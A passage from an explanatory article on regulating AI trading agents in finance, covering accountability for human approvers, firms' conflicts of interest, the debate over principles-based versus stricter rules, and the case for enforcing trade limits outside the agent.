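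A risk officer who approves a trade is responsible for the quality of the review. The firm should not treat that approval as transferring its own responsibility to the officer, especially if the officer had three minutes and a misleading summary. The FSB's draft recommends recording which staff are responsible at each stage of an AI system's life. For a trading agent, the record could name the people who own the strategy, set the limits, maintain the gate and approve exceptions.

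Approving more trades can also benefit the firm at the client's expense. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, points out that a firm that charges per transaction earns more when an agent trades around the clock. Such a firm has a conflict of interest when it decides how active its clients' agents may be. An independent approver would need to check both whether each order is within the limits and whether frequent trading serves the client.

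### The argument over stricter rules

Financial firms have generally resisted detailed rules on AI. In July, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade group, urged the FSB to keep its approach principles-based and technology-neutral. It argued that authorities should not turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules, and it welcomed the FSB's recognition that failing to adopt AI also carries risks. British firms likewise strongly prefer the existing rules to a separate regime for AI, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

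The FCA largely agrees. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled out AI-specific regulations in December 2025 because the technology changes "every three to six months", as Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025) reports. He promised to intervene only in "egregious failures that are not dealt with". On 13 October 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that the FCA's priority was to make full use of its existing powers.

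Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, raised the opposite objection to the FSB's draft. It fears that firms with a commercial interest in moving fast will choose only the voluntary practices they already follow. The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version but left it voluntary, so it addressed only part of this criticism.

Rathi's argument about the pace of change is persuasive for rules about particular models or ways of testing them, but weaker for rules about gates. A check that rejects an order above a fixed size works the same way whichever model proposed the order, and Europe has required such checks for algorithmic trading since 2018. A single dollar threshold for human approval would be harder to justify, because $10,000 is a large trade for many retail customers and a trivial one for a pension fund. Regulators could instead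 require firms to enforce their own thresholds outside the agent, much as RTS 6 prescribes types of limit and leaves the numbers to the firm.

The FCA may address some of this in a framework for "agentic finance" that it plans to develop with industry, other regulators and AI companies. The framework is meant to cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions.
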